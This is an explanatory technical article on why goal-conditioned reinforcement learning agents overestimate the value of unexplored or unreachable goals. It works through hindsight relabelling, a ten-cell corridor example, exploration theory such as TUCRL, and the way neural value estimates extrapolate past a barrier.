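# Overconfidence about unfamiliar goals in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

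## Goal-conditioned agents and the goals they have achieved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most agents learn one task, but a goal-conditioned agent learns many at once. It takes its current situation and a goal as input, and outputs an action that should bring it closer to the goal. For example, an agent in a house should be able to use the same network to walk to the kitchen or to find the stairs to the attic, depending on which goal it is given.

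A goal-conditioned agent learns mostly from goals it has already reached, because it has examples of success for those goals. If a user gives it a goal outside that set, the agent may treat the goal as nearby even when it has no way of reaching it. This error is overconfidence about an unfamiliar goal.

### States, goals and the goal value

The usual model of the setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An ordinary policy π(a | s) takes the state as input, while a goal-conditioned policy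 π(a | s, g) also takes a goal g.

A goal need not specify the whole state. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) define each goal by a test that a state either passes or fails. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm pushes a box to a target position on a table, and any state with the box close enough to the target passes, whatever the arm is doing. They also assume that, given any state, one can find a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial in the box task, where the box's current position gives such a goal, but the training method described below depends on this assumption.

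The reward is normally sparse, meaning it changes only when the agent reaches the goal. The designer then doesn't have to invent a reward for partial progress, which is surprisingly hard. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the distance between object and target, none of their agents solved any of the three robot-arm tasks.

Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and that the episode ends on arrival. The expected discounted reward is then

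V(s, g) = E[γ^τ],

where τ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach g from s. This is the goal value. If the agent never arrives, τ is infinite and γ^∞ counts as 0. Where actions have certain results and the policy takes the shortest route, the formula reduces to γ^d, with d the length of that route, as *GTRL* (2026) sets out. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away has a value of 0.90, a goal 100 steps away 0.37, and a goal 500 steps away less than 0.01.

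A large goal value is much more informative than a small one, which could mean that the goal is either remote or unreachable. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chance of reaching a goal g within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1). At γ = 0.99, a true value of 0.9 guarantees at least a 54% chance of arriving within 100 steps. If an agent assigns 0.9 to a room behind a solid wall, a few failed 100-step attempts should be enough to cast serious doubt on that value. The paper also proves that when no policy can reach g, the value is exactly 0 under every policy.

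### Learning from a failed path

The agent records its steps in a replay buffer, a large memory in which each entry holds a state, an action, the next state and the goal the agent was pursuing. The learning algorithm draws entries at random and adjusts a neural network's estimates of goal value toward a target. The target is γ if the step reached the goal, and otherwise γ times the network's own estimate for the next state. Such algorithms are "off-policy", meaning they can learn from steps the agent took under an older policy or while pursuing a different goal.

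When rewards are sparse, this process gives the agent little to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent flipping bits at random will in practice never reach the target. Their standard agent solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) describe the general difficulty as the long-horizon problem. The chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the number of steps required.

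Hindsight relabelling is the standard remedy. It relies on the fact that a goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. A recorded step therefore still describes the environment accurately when the algorithm pairs it with a different goal.

Suppose an agent starts in the hall of a house with the kitchen as its goal. It walks to the dining room, the study and then the library, where the episode ends. The path contains no success for the kitchen goal, but it can be replayed with the library as the goal. The step from the study to the library then reaches the goal, so its target is 0.99. Once the network has learned this value, the step from the dining room to the study has a target of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and the step out of the hall has a target of about 0.97. The agent has now learned a route from the hall to the library, even though it never found the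 kitchen. The original entries, with the kitchen as the goal, stay in the buffer beside the new ones. In the bit-flipping task, adding replays with new goals was the only change, and it raised the number of bits the agent could handle from 13 to 50.

Someone has to decide which substitute goals to use, and Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several rules. For the middle step of the path, from the dining room to the study, they work as follows:

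- "Final" always picks the last state of the episode, the library.
- "Future" picks at random among states that came later in the same episode, so the study or the library.
- "Episode" picks any state from the same episode, so the hall can also come up, although it lies behind the agent.
- "Random" picks any state from the whole of training, such as an attic that the agent once reached from a different starting point.

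At step t of a path that ends at step T, the "future" strategy draws goals from the pool {φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}, where φ maps a state to the goal it satisfies. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which differs slightly from the original because it also includes the current state.

These rules differ in what the agent can learn about reachability. Under "future", every substitute goal comes with a demonstration, because the agent went on to reach it from the state it is paired with. A goal drawn at random from the whole record may not be reachable from its paired state. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, treat these random state-goal pairs as unlabelled data, with an unknown mixture of reachable and unreachable goals.

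With four or eight substitute goals per step, "future" performed best on all three arm tasks. It was also the only rule that came close to solving the hardest one, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach. Every rule except "random" solved the two easier tasks almost perfectly. The field has since adopted "future". Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, describe hindsight relabelling with a goal from later in the episode as the ubiquitous method when the reward is binary and ends the task, and Yang and colleagues train their own agents with "future".

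### Achieved, self-set and commanded goals

Pitis and colleagues distinguish three distributions of an agent's goals. The first, the achieved-goal distribution, describes how often each goal has been achieved in the agent's experience. A goal is achieved if some state in that experience satisfies it, whether or not the agent was trying for it. In the house, an agent that passes through the dining room, the study and the library on a failed trip to the kitchen has achieved all three as goals. The second distribution covers the goals the agent pursues while it gathers experience, which it may set for itself. The third covers the goals a user gives the agent at test time.

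In the simplest set-up, the agent practises on the goals that users will later ask for. This works if practice sometimes brings the agent near those goals. Pitis and colleagues trained a relabelling agent to lift a box to greater and greater heights, and beyond a certain height it could no longer learn the task in reasonable time. Relabelling teaches an agent about goals it has achieved, and this agent had achieved none at those heights. Many later agents set their own practice goals for this reason. Users can then ask for a much wider range of goals than the agent has practised. For example, *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) trains agents on self-chosen goals, with the aim that a user can later send them to any observation made in the environment.

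A goal is out-of-distribution if it has little or no weight in the achieved-goal distribution, even if the agent has often pursued it. For example, if an agent has tried to reach the kitchen a thousand times without success, the kitchen is still out-of-distribution.

An agent that kept a separate table of values for each goal would have no values for a goal it had never achieved, but a neural network returns a value for any state and goal. That value is often useful because nearby goals tend to have similar values. Andrychowicz and colleagues present this as a strength, since their agent can learn to achieve a goal it never observed in training. The corresponding weakness was also known by 2019, when *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* warned that its learned measure of reachability gives reasonable predictions only for goals that resemble the states in its training data.

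### Unexplored, blocked and impossible goals

A goal is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the goals the agent has achieved. The agent may still be able to reach such a goal, or be unable to reach a familiar one, because what it can reach depends on the environment.

An unexplored goal is one that the agent can reach from its current state but has not yet achieved, such as a room at the end of an open hallway that the agent has never walked down. The room's true goal value is above zero under a policy that goes there.

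A blocked goal is a real state that the agent could reach from somewhere else but cannot reach from where it is. Yang and colleagues give an example with two isolated rooms. Each episode starts the agent in one room, and every tile in the other room is blocked for that episode. One-way passages have the same effect, since an agent that drops through a trapdoor may have no way back to the floor above.

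Blocked goals are easy to misclassify because the agent may already be familiar with them. If the agent stood on the goal tile in an earlier episode, that tile has weight in the achieved-goal distribution, but the combination of this goal with the current starting point is unfamiliar.

An impossible goal corresponds to no state of the environment. Åström and colleagues test their agents on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells, ten of which are cliff. An agent that steps onto the cliff is sent back to the start, so it never occupies a cliff cell. The cliff cells are still numbered, so they can be entered as goals. Even a perfect agent can reach only 38 of the 48 cells, about 79%. When goals are pictures, a model that generates pictures can also produce impossible goals. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) mention one example, a map with no agent on it, in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets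 during Planning*.

Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between blocked and impossible goals, which they call "temporarily infeasible" and "permanently infeasible". Both kinds are unreachable and have a true goal value of 0. They also define feasibility relative to a time limit, which differs from reachability in the sense used for goal values. A goal 400 steps away is out of reach in a 300-step episode, but it is still reachable in that sense and has a small positive value. A goal that the agent reaches only with a lot of luck is also reachable, with a small positive value.

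### Overconfidence and ordinary failure

An agent is overconfident about a goal when its estimate of the goal's value is higher than the true value. The amount of overconfidence is the estimate minus the true value, so measuring it requires knowing the true value. In a small gridworld, a researcher can compute the true value by dynamic programming, working outward from the goal cell by cell, and Zhao and colleagues built their test environments with this in mind. A goal known to be unreachable needs no such computation, because its true value is 0 and the whole estimate is error.

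A strongly negative value estimate can still be overconfident. Many agents, including those of Andrychowicz and colleagues, receive a reward of −1 for every step until they reach the goal, so an unreachable goal should have a value of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) converts value to distance with d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V), which gives about 51 steps for an estimate of −40. On the scale from 0 to 1, that estimate is a goal value of 0.6 for a goal that the agent will never reach.

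For reachable goals, the true value also depends on the policy. A clumsy agent may have a true value of 0.3 for a goal where an expert's is 0.8, so an estimate of 0.5 would be too high for the agent and too low for the expert. The natural comparison is with the true value under the policy that the estimate is supposed to describe. For unreachable goals, the choice of policy doesn't matter because the true value is 0 under every policy.

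An agent behaves overconfidently when it keeps pursuing a goal as if the goal's value were higher than it is. The obvious measure is the share of attempts that go to unreachable goals. Yang and colleagues count how often their agents select such goals in two gridworlds where the researchers know exactly which cells are reachable. Zhao and colleagues count how often a planning agent adopts an infeasible target as its next step.

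The share needs a baseline, though, because an agent can choose unreachable goals without estimating what it can reach. An agent that picks goals uniformly in Cliff Walking will spend about 21% of its attempts on cliff cells, and one that always heads for the least-visited cell may spend more. When a user sets the goal and the agent cannot stop or choose another, its persistence is also little evidence of what it estimates. Conversely, an agent can overestimate a goal without pursuing it. If it gives an unreachable goal an estimate of 0.3 and a reachable one 0.8, and picks the goal with the higher estimate, its behavior won't show the error.

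An agent can fail to reach a goal without being overconfident. In Frozen Lake, another environment that Åström and colleagues use, the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways, so for some goals even the best policy sometimes ends in a hole. An agent whose estimate allows for this risk is not overconfident when it fails. An agent may also fail because it has not practised enough or has forgotten what it learned.

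An agent that never reaches a goal has a success rate of zero whether the goal is unreachable or merely difficult, so success rates cannot separate these cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent's failure rate relative to an optimal agent. This is a sensible measure of competence, but it does not separate the cases either, because the optimal agent also fails every time on an unreachable goal, and every agent therefore counts as flawless there. Overconfidence alone is not goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in conditions that differ from training.

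### A corridor with a door or a wall

A row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, is enough to make the difficulty precise. The agent can move one cell left or right and observes only the number of the cell it is in. It has visited cells 0 to 5 but never cells 6 to 9. Nothing blocks movement between cells 6 and 9.

The corridor has two versions, which differ only in what lies between cells 5 and 6. In world A, it is a stiff door. Each time the agent pushes right from cell 5, there is a 1% chance that the door opens and the agent moves into cell 6; otherwise it stays in cell 5. In world B, it is a wall, so pushing right from cell 5 never moves the agent. For an agent in cell 5, cell 9 is an unexplored goal in world A and a blocked goal in world B.

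## Theory: why experience cannot separate an unreachable goal from an unexplored one

Suppose the agent moves among cells 0 to 5 for a million steps but never pushes right from cell 5. Its record will look the same in worlds A and B, because only that action has different results in them. The agent therefore cannot determine from the record whether cell 9 is an unexplored goal or a blocked one.

### Two worlds with the same record

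Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of experience is worth. The probability of a whole record is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the chance that the agent picks its action, times the chance P(s′ | s, a) of the result. The agent chooses on the basis of what it has seen so far, so the chance of its choice is the same in both worlds. Any step on which the worlds agree therefore leaves their relative odds unchanged. A failed push from cell 5 has a probability of 0.99 in world A and 1 in world B, so it multiplies the odds of world A by 0.99. If the agent starts at even odds and fails n times, the probability of world A is

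0.99^n / (1 + 0.99^n).

After 100 failed pushes this is still about 27%, and after 300 it is about 5%. If the agent never pushes, it stays at 50%.

At γ = 0.99, an agent in cell 5 that keeps pushing right has a goal value of about 0.48 for cell 9 in world A and 0 in world B. If the agent cannot tell the worlds apart, a reasonable estimate is the average of the two values, weighted by the probability of each world.

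| Failed pushes | Chance of failing this often if there is a door | Probability of world A | Average goal value of cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.24 |
| 32 | 72% | 42% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 37% | 27% | 0.13 |
| 300 | 5% | 5% | 0.02 |
| 460 | 1% | 1% | below 0.01 |

If the agent steps into cell 6 even once, it must be in world A, but repeated failures never prove that it is in world B. Often reaching cell 9 in episodes that started in cell 8 doesn't help either, because the route from there doesn't cross the barrier.

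The table also makes the agent's problem easier by assuming it knows that a door, if there is one, opens 1% of the time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider an agent that doesn't know such a probability. The agent starts in a state g with two actions and wants to reach a state h. In one environment, the first action leads to h with a small probability p, and the second leads to another state, q, with the same probability. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Until the agent leaves g, it can only guess which action leads to h, and it will guess wrong half the time. The chance that it leaves g within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any N, this chance is arbitrarily close to zero if p is small enough.

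Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, turn the same argument into a count of trials. They ask how many samples it takes to certify that a given policy is certain to reach its target eventually. If everything depends on one transition of probability ε, and the certificate should be right with probability 1 − δ, the number is at least

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

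If a door opens on 1% of pushes, it takes about 300 pushes to have a 95% chance of seeing it open. If it opens on 0.1% of pushes, it takes about 3,000. Because this probability, ε, can be arbitrarily small, no push budget based only on the number of states, the number of actions and the allowed probability of error, δ, is enough, as a counterexample with three states shows.

### Trials the agent never makes

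Whether an agent makes the necessary pushes depends on the goals it sets. If it practises only on goals it has achieved, cells 0 to 5, it never needs to push right from cell 5. An attempt to reach cell 5 ends on arrival, and reaching any of the other cells from there requires moving left. As the agent gets better at its practice goals, it makes fewer pushes.

The only remaining source of these pushes is random exploration. If the agent acts at random on one step in ten, it pushes right on about one in twenty of its steps from cell 5, so it would need about 6,000 steps from that cell to make 300 pushes.

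Hindsight relabelling cannot supply the missing evidence about cell 9. A failed push leaves the agent in cell 5, so the substitute goals from that path are cell 5 and whichever of cells 0 to 4 it visits. Cell 9 is never among them, so the agent's estimate for it depends on how its network extrapolates from other goals.

An agent that sets cell 9 as its goal does make the trials. These are exploration in world A and wasted effort in world B, but the agent behaves the same way in both until the door opens. Any method that sends an agent to the edge of its experience, as SUN does, has to accept the risk of wasting effort on an unreachable goal.

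### Optimistic learners and TUCRL

Some agents try far too often to reach states that may be unreachable. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) studies agents that maximise reward and receive no goals from a user. These agents must also decide whether to try, because a state they have never visited might be the most rewarding one.

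UCRL, a standard algorithm of this type, optimistically assumes that an unvisited state gives the maximum reward and that each action leads there with the highest probability consistent with the data. This works well if the agent can reach every state, because it will eventually visit the state, observe its actual reward and correct the assumption. If the state is unreachable, the agent never corrects the assumption and keeps trying to reach it.

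Unreachable states are common because designers often define the states as every combination of a few variables. In Mountain Car, the variables are a simulated car's position and velocity. The usual set of states includes one where the car is moving right at the far left edge of the track, but the car would need a run-up from beyond the edge to get there. In Taxi, where the agent drives passengers around a small grid, 100 of the 500 defined states are unreachable.

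Fruit and colleagues measure the lost reward as regret, which is the total reward an optimal policy would collect on average over T steps minus the total the agent collects. UCRL's regret grows linearly with T when some states are unreachable, so it loses about as much reward per step after a million steps as after a thousand. An agent that ignored unvisited states could also have linear regret, because it could get stuck in one part of a large environment.

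Their own algorithm, TUCRL, gives up on unseen transitions provisionally. Let N be the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, S the number of states, A the number of actions and t the number of steps so far. Once

N − 1 > √(t/(SA)),

TUCRL assumes that this action cannot lead to any state the agent has not yet visited. Until then it stays as optimistic as UCRL.

If an outcome has never occurred in N tries, the paper's confidence interval allows it a probability of at most (49/3)·b/(N − 1), where b grows with the logarithm of t. TUCRL assumes that any real transition has a probability of at least (49/3)·b·√(SA/t), a bound that falls over time. It rules the outcome out when the first bound is below the second. The factor (49/3)·b cancels, which gives the rule above.

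The corridor has S = 10 and A = 2, so at t = 20,000 the threshold is √(20,000/20), or about 32 tries. After that many failed tries, the agent treats the barrier as a wall, although 32 pushes would miss the door in world A about 72% of the time. The rule therefore limits the number of trials but is a weak test of whether there is a door. With these numbers, the guessed floor is above 1, so the confidence interval hasn't excluded any value.

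TUCRL can judge an action too early and still recover, because the threshold keeps rising. At t = 80,000 it reaches 63, so an action with 33 tries counts as uncertain again and the agent returns to it. By about 1.8 million steps the threshold is 300, and the chance that the agent still hasn't found the door has fallen to 5%.

Going back takes up a small share of the agent's steps. Fruit and colleagues prove that the agent takes at most 2(√(S_C·A·T) + S_C·A) doubtful actions in T steps, where S_C is the number of states it can reach. In world B, S_C is 6, so the limit is about 1,000 of the first 20,000 steps (5%) and about 9,800 of the first two million (0.5%).

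In the taxi task, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned normally. With the 100 unreachable states removed, the two performed about equally well. In a smaller task with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret rose in jumps, one each time the algorithm again treated the unreachable state as possibly reachable. The gaps between jumps grew longer over time.

### Why an efficient learner keeps trying

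Fruit and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can settle whether a state is unreachable or just unexplored and then stop losing reward to find out. Their example has two states, x and y, and the agent starts in x. Action d keeps it there and gives a reward of 1/2. Action b gives no reward, but with an unknown probability ε it moves the agent to y, where the agent can get a reward of 1 on every step. If ε is above zero, the agent should keep taking b until it reaches y, however long that takes. If ε is zero, each try of b loses a reward of 1/2.

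Until the agent reaches y, its history is the same for every value of ε, so the number of times it tries b in T steps without success, N, does not depend on ε. The chance that all N tries fail is (1 − ε)^N. If ε = 1/N and N is at least 10, this chance is more than a third. An agent that fails loses at least T/2 compared with the optimal policy, so the expected regret for this ε is at least T/6.

The agent must therefore keep raising N, but it can try b only about ln T times if its regret is to grow no faster than logarithmically when ε is zero. Logarithmic growth is the best rate that UCRL achieves when all states are reachable. If ε is 1%, the agent needs around 100 tries to have a decent chance of getting through, and those would take e^100 steps, a number with 44 digits. If it could try b √T times, 100 tries would take only 10,000 steps. In general, no algorithm can have logarithmic regret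 at ε = 0 and also learn every other case in time polynomial in 1/ε.

An agent that is still pushing at the wall after 20,000 steps is not necessarily overconfident, because efficient learning may require those attempts. The warning sign of overconfidence is that the share of attempts spent on the wall stays constant as failures accumulate, since TUCRL shows that this share can shrink toward zero.

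### What breaks the deadlock

A time limit on each attempt is one solution. Fruit and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise when the agent restarts after a known number of steps, since it then only has to explore what it can reach in that many steps. Knowing the total length of training is not enough, because their impossibility proof applies even to an agent that knows it.

Suppose each attempt in the corridor starts in cell 5 and lasts ten steps. To reach cell 9 in time, the agent must get through the door within seven pushes. Its chance of doing so is about 7% in world A and 0 in world B, so mistaking one world for the other shifts the estimate by only about 7 percentage points. If the door opens on one push in a thousand, the difference is under 1 point. The agent still doesn't know whether there is a door, but its chances are nearly the same either way. Yang, Littman and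 Carbin prove a general version of this result for objectives written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach h". They show that a learner can have a guarantee after finitely many steps only if some fixed number of steps always decides whether it has met the objective.

Discounting has a similar effect, so the problem is milder for goal-conditioned agents than these theorems suggest. At γ = 0.99, the goal value of cell 9 is 0.48 if the door opens on 1% of pushes, 0.09 if it opens on 0.1% and only 0.01 if it opens on 0.01%. A door that rarely opens can stay hidden for a very long time, but an agent that treats it as a wall makes almost no error in the goal value. The agent still has to push to rule out doors that open often enough to matter. Discounting also changes the question, as *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda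 and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The paper cites a proof that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards always preserves the best policy, or even a nearly best one.

A known lower bound on transition probabilities helps more directly. If the agent knows that every possible outcome of an action has at least a 1% chance of occurring, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the barrier is a wall after about 300 failed pushes. If actions are deterministic, the bound is 1 and a single failed push is proof. In the analysis by Akshay and colleagues, the number of samples needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of doubtful steps between the agent and the goal. They leave open whether this growth is unavoidable.

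An agent that isn't given a floor can guess one. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues does this in stages, assuming a floor of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. For the corridor's door, the guess is first low enough at the seventh stage, when it reaches 1/128. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, but the agent cannot tell when it has reached that point because that depends on the same unknown probabilities.

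A map of which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, would settle whether the goal is reachable. In world A, the map would show a link between cells 5 and 6. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier guarantees that relied on this kind of knowledge, but that is a strong assumption for an agent that is supposed to be exploring. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) adopts the probability floor as a much weaker assumption.

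### Learning only the goals within reach

Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, avoid the deadlock by limiting which states the agent must learn to reach. The agent receives no reward and has an action that returns it to the start at any time. It only has to learn policies for states it can reach from the start within a given limit of L steps on average.

Lim and Auer showed that even finding all the states within L steps can take a number of trials exponential in L. Suppose one action from the start drops the agent into one of a thousand rooms at random, and each room has a different correct exit to the same courtyard. An agent that knew all the exits could reach the courtyard in two steps, but to learn them it would have to practise in rooms that it cannot revisit at will. Lim and Auer therefore count a state only if the agent can reach it within L steps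 by way of other states that already count.

Gajane, Auer and Ortner, in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*, describe an algorithm for this setting. Whenever the agent masters a state, it tries every action there about

L · log(8AL|K|²/δ)

times, where |K| is the number of states mastered so far and δ is the accepted chance of error. This is enough to find, with high probability, any neighbouring state that an action reaches with a probability of at least 1/L. The step limit thus provides the missing floor, since a rarer transition would take more than L tries on average. The agent then takes each newly seen state as a target and either masters it or rejects it. A rejection isn't final. When the agent masters another state, rejected neighbours become candidates again, because there may now be a route to them.

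Suppose the agent starts in cell 0 of the corridor with L = 200. With the reset as a third action, six mastered cells and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 3,000 pushes from cell 5. The agent will almost certainly find the door if there is one, and if there is a wall instead, it stops with cells 0 to 5 as its answer. With L = 50, the agent doesn't need to know which world it is in, because cell 9 is outside the limit in both. Even in world A, reaching it takes 108 steps on average.

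Unreachable states add little to the exploration needed by DisCo, the algorithm in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020). The amount depends mainly on how many states are within reach, and only logarithmically on how many exist in total. DisCo stops when its data show with high confidence that it has missed no state within the limit.

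If a user then asks for cell 9 in world B, an agent of this kind can report that it has no policy for that goal. The usual goal-conditioned network has no list of mastered goals, and it outputs a value for cell 9 just as it does for cell 3.

### From ignorance to overconfidence

None of these arguments proves that agents err toward overconfidence. Before its first push, an agent that uses the average in the table gives cell 9 a value of 0.24. This is 0.24 too high in world B and 0.24 too low in world A, so the errors cancel out if the two worlds are equally common. A pessimistic agent that gives every unachieved goal a value of 0 has no more information, yet it is never overconfident about such goals. The drawback is that it never looks for the door in world A. UCRL overestimates unfamiliar goals instead, but only because it is designed to treat the unknown as promising.

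An agent can also keep its ignorance separate from its estimate. Palasamudram and colleagues maintain a lower and an upper bound on the chance of reaching the goal, which start at 0 and 1 for every state outside the goal. When the agent has tried an action only a few times, their method leaves part of the probability unassigned. It counts this part as certain failure in the lower bound and as certain success in the upper bound. After 100 failed pushes, with a 5% error tolerance, the unassigned part is about 14%. With only a single goal value, 0.5 could mean that half the agent's attempts succeeded or that it has never tried.

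The direction of the error therefore depends on what the agent substitutes for the missing evidence, which for a neural network depends on training. Testing only on unreachable goals can easily be misleading. Their true value is 0 and estimates cannot be lower, so every error is an overestimate, even for an agent whose beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Evidence of a real bias must also include unexplored goals, whose value an agent can underestimate as well as overestimate.

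## Analysis of training: what relabelled experience teaches about unfamiliar goals

A goal-conditioned network's value for cell 9 depends on which state-goal pairs it is trained on and how it generalises from them to other goals. With hindsight relabelling, most of these pairs are successes.

### A record of successes

Even if an agent fails at every goal it sets, relabelled entries make up 80% of its training data with four substitute goals per step, and 89% with eight. Under the "future" strategy, the agent went on to reach the substitute goal in every relabelled entry. Lei and colleagues present this as a strength, because even a failed path gives the agent a dense learning signal. But these entries are a biased sample of what happens when the agent tries to reach a goal.

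World A shows how large the bias can be. If each episode starts in cell 5 and lasts until the door opens or the agent has pushed ten times, "future" can pair a push with cell 6 only in episodes where the door opened, which is about one in ten. Within those episodes, the last pushes are more likely to be paired with cell 6 because they have fewer later states to draw from, so about 45% of the pushes relabelled with cell 6 are ones that opened the door. At γ = 0.95, an agent trained only on these entries would value cell 6 at 0.90 from cell 5, when the true value is 0.16. If the agent was aiming for cell 6 all along and keeps one original entry for every four substitutes, the share of pushes that opened the door falls to about 5% and the estimate to 0.47.

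The agent has at least reached cell 6. For a goal it has never achieved, only the original entries record its failures, and some methods discard those entries. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), for example, trains a policy to copy the actions on relabelled paths as if an expert had produced them. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) object in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* that an agent trained this way learns nothing about the goal it missed.

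Their variant imitates each path's actions for the goals the path reached. It also adjusts the actions' estimated chance of success at the original goal, based on how close to that goal the path ended. A second network scores this closeness. It learns from the agent's own paths which states lie near each other in time. The variant matches or beats the leading methods based on GCSL and hindsight relabelling. But if the agent has never visited the original goal, the score is itself an extrapolation. For example, if the network has learned that cells with neighbouring numbers are close in time, it could score an attempt to reach cell 6 that ended in cell 5 as a near success.

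"Random" relabelling also gives the agent failures to train on. Zhao and colleagues point out that "future" shows the agent only goals that lie ahead of it, which leaves it unprepared for a goal that lies behind. Under "future", an agent that drops through a trapdoor never trains on reaching the upper floor from the cellar, although it has visited both. "Random" can pair the cellar with the upper floor as a goal, and no recorded step from the cellar leads back up. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) derive that a share of (1 + γ)/2 of training goals should be random, or 97.5% at γ = 0.95, and their experiments support this. When Matthews and colleagues compared relabelling rules on a game with many goals, one random goal and one achieved goal per step worked best.

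But "random" picks goals only from states the agent has visited, so it never produces cell 8 as a goal for an agent that has stayed in cells 0 to 5. Zhao and colleagues add two relabelling rules, PERTASK and GENERATE. GENERATE can also produce goals the agent has never visited.

### What the update leaves out

For a step from s to s′ and a goal g, the temporal-difference update is

V(s, g) ← V(s, g) + α[y − V(s, g)],

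where α is a small step size and y is the target, γ on arrival and γV(s′, g) otherwise. A network cannot change one value in isolation, so training instead reduces the total squared error

L = Σ w(s, s′, g) · [y − V(s, g)]²,

where the weight w is how often training pairs that step with that goal.

If training never samples cell 8 as a goal, w is zero for every step paired with it. The network's values for cell 8 don't affect the targets for other goals either, because each goal's target uses only values for that goal. Two networks that agree on cells 0 to 5 therefore have the same error L, whatever they output for cell 8. Training still changes the estimate for cell 8, but only as a side effect of fitting other goals, because all goals share the network's weights.

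### Extending the values past the barrier

Suppose the agent is in cell 0 and has learned the values of cells 1 to 5 perfectly. At γ = 0.95, these values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.77. Each is 95% of the one before, so a network that continues the pattern gives cell 8 a value of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. A straight line fitted to the five values gives about 0.64.

To reach cell 8 in world A, the agent takes five steps to cell 5, gets through the door and takes two more steps. If p is the chance that a push opens the door, the true value is

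γ⁵ · [pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)] · γ² = 0.77 × 0.16 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11.

The network fits its data perfectly, but its estimate of 0.66 is about six times too high in world A and should be 0 in world B. The estimate would be exactly right if nothing stood between cells 5 and 6.

The error is larger near the barrier. Cell 8 is three cells from cell 5, and the record contains many goals three cells away, all with a value of 0.86. Cell 8 is therefore not unusual to a network that goes by the difference between cell numbers, and the network will give it the same value, although its true value in world A is 0.14.

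Training can correct the estimate once the goal is sampled. Suppose the agent tries for cell 8 in world B, pushes at the wall a few times and keeps the original entries. No recorded step reaches cell 8, so every target is 0.95 times another estimate for cell 8, and each full pass over the record lowers the highest estimate by at least 5%. If the values are stored in a table, an estimate of 0.86 falls below 0.1 within 42 passes. At γ = 0.99, the estimate would start at 0.97 and may take up to 227 passes to fall below 0.1.

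Zhao and colleagues use the same mechanism with distances. Their rule estimates a state's distance to a target as one more than the next state's distance to it. The estimate for an unreachable target therefore grows without limit, but only if training keeps sampling that target.

Sampling the goal is not enough to correct its value estimates if the agent has never pushed right from cell 5. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a, g) for each action a, and their target uses the highest of these values in the next state. If the untried push has an initial value of 0.86, no recorded step corrects it. The other estimates for cell 8 then settle at values based on it, from 0.81 in cell 4 down to 0.66 in cell 0. These estimates are all wrong, but they satisfy the update at every recorded step.

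### Choosing the highest estimate

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it overestimates, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose every goal has a true value of 0.5, and the agent's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.65 among ten goals and about 0.75 among a hundred.

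Unfamiliar goals are especially likely to have the highest estimate because their errors are larger. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 for ten familiar goals and 0.2 for ten unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar goal will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. This happens even when the estimates have no upward bias.

An overestimate doesn't always affect the agent's choice. In the corridor, an agent in cell 0 that picks the goal with the highest value will pick cell 1, at 0.95, and ignore cell 8. But suppose there is a coin in cell 8 and another in a familiar side room ten steps from cell 0. The side room has a value of 0.60 and cell 8 has an estimated value of 0.66, so an agent that wants a coin heads for cell 8. Its real chance of success there is much worse in world A and zero in world B.

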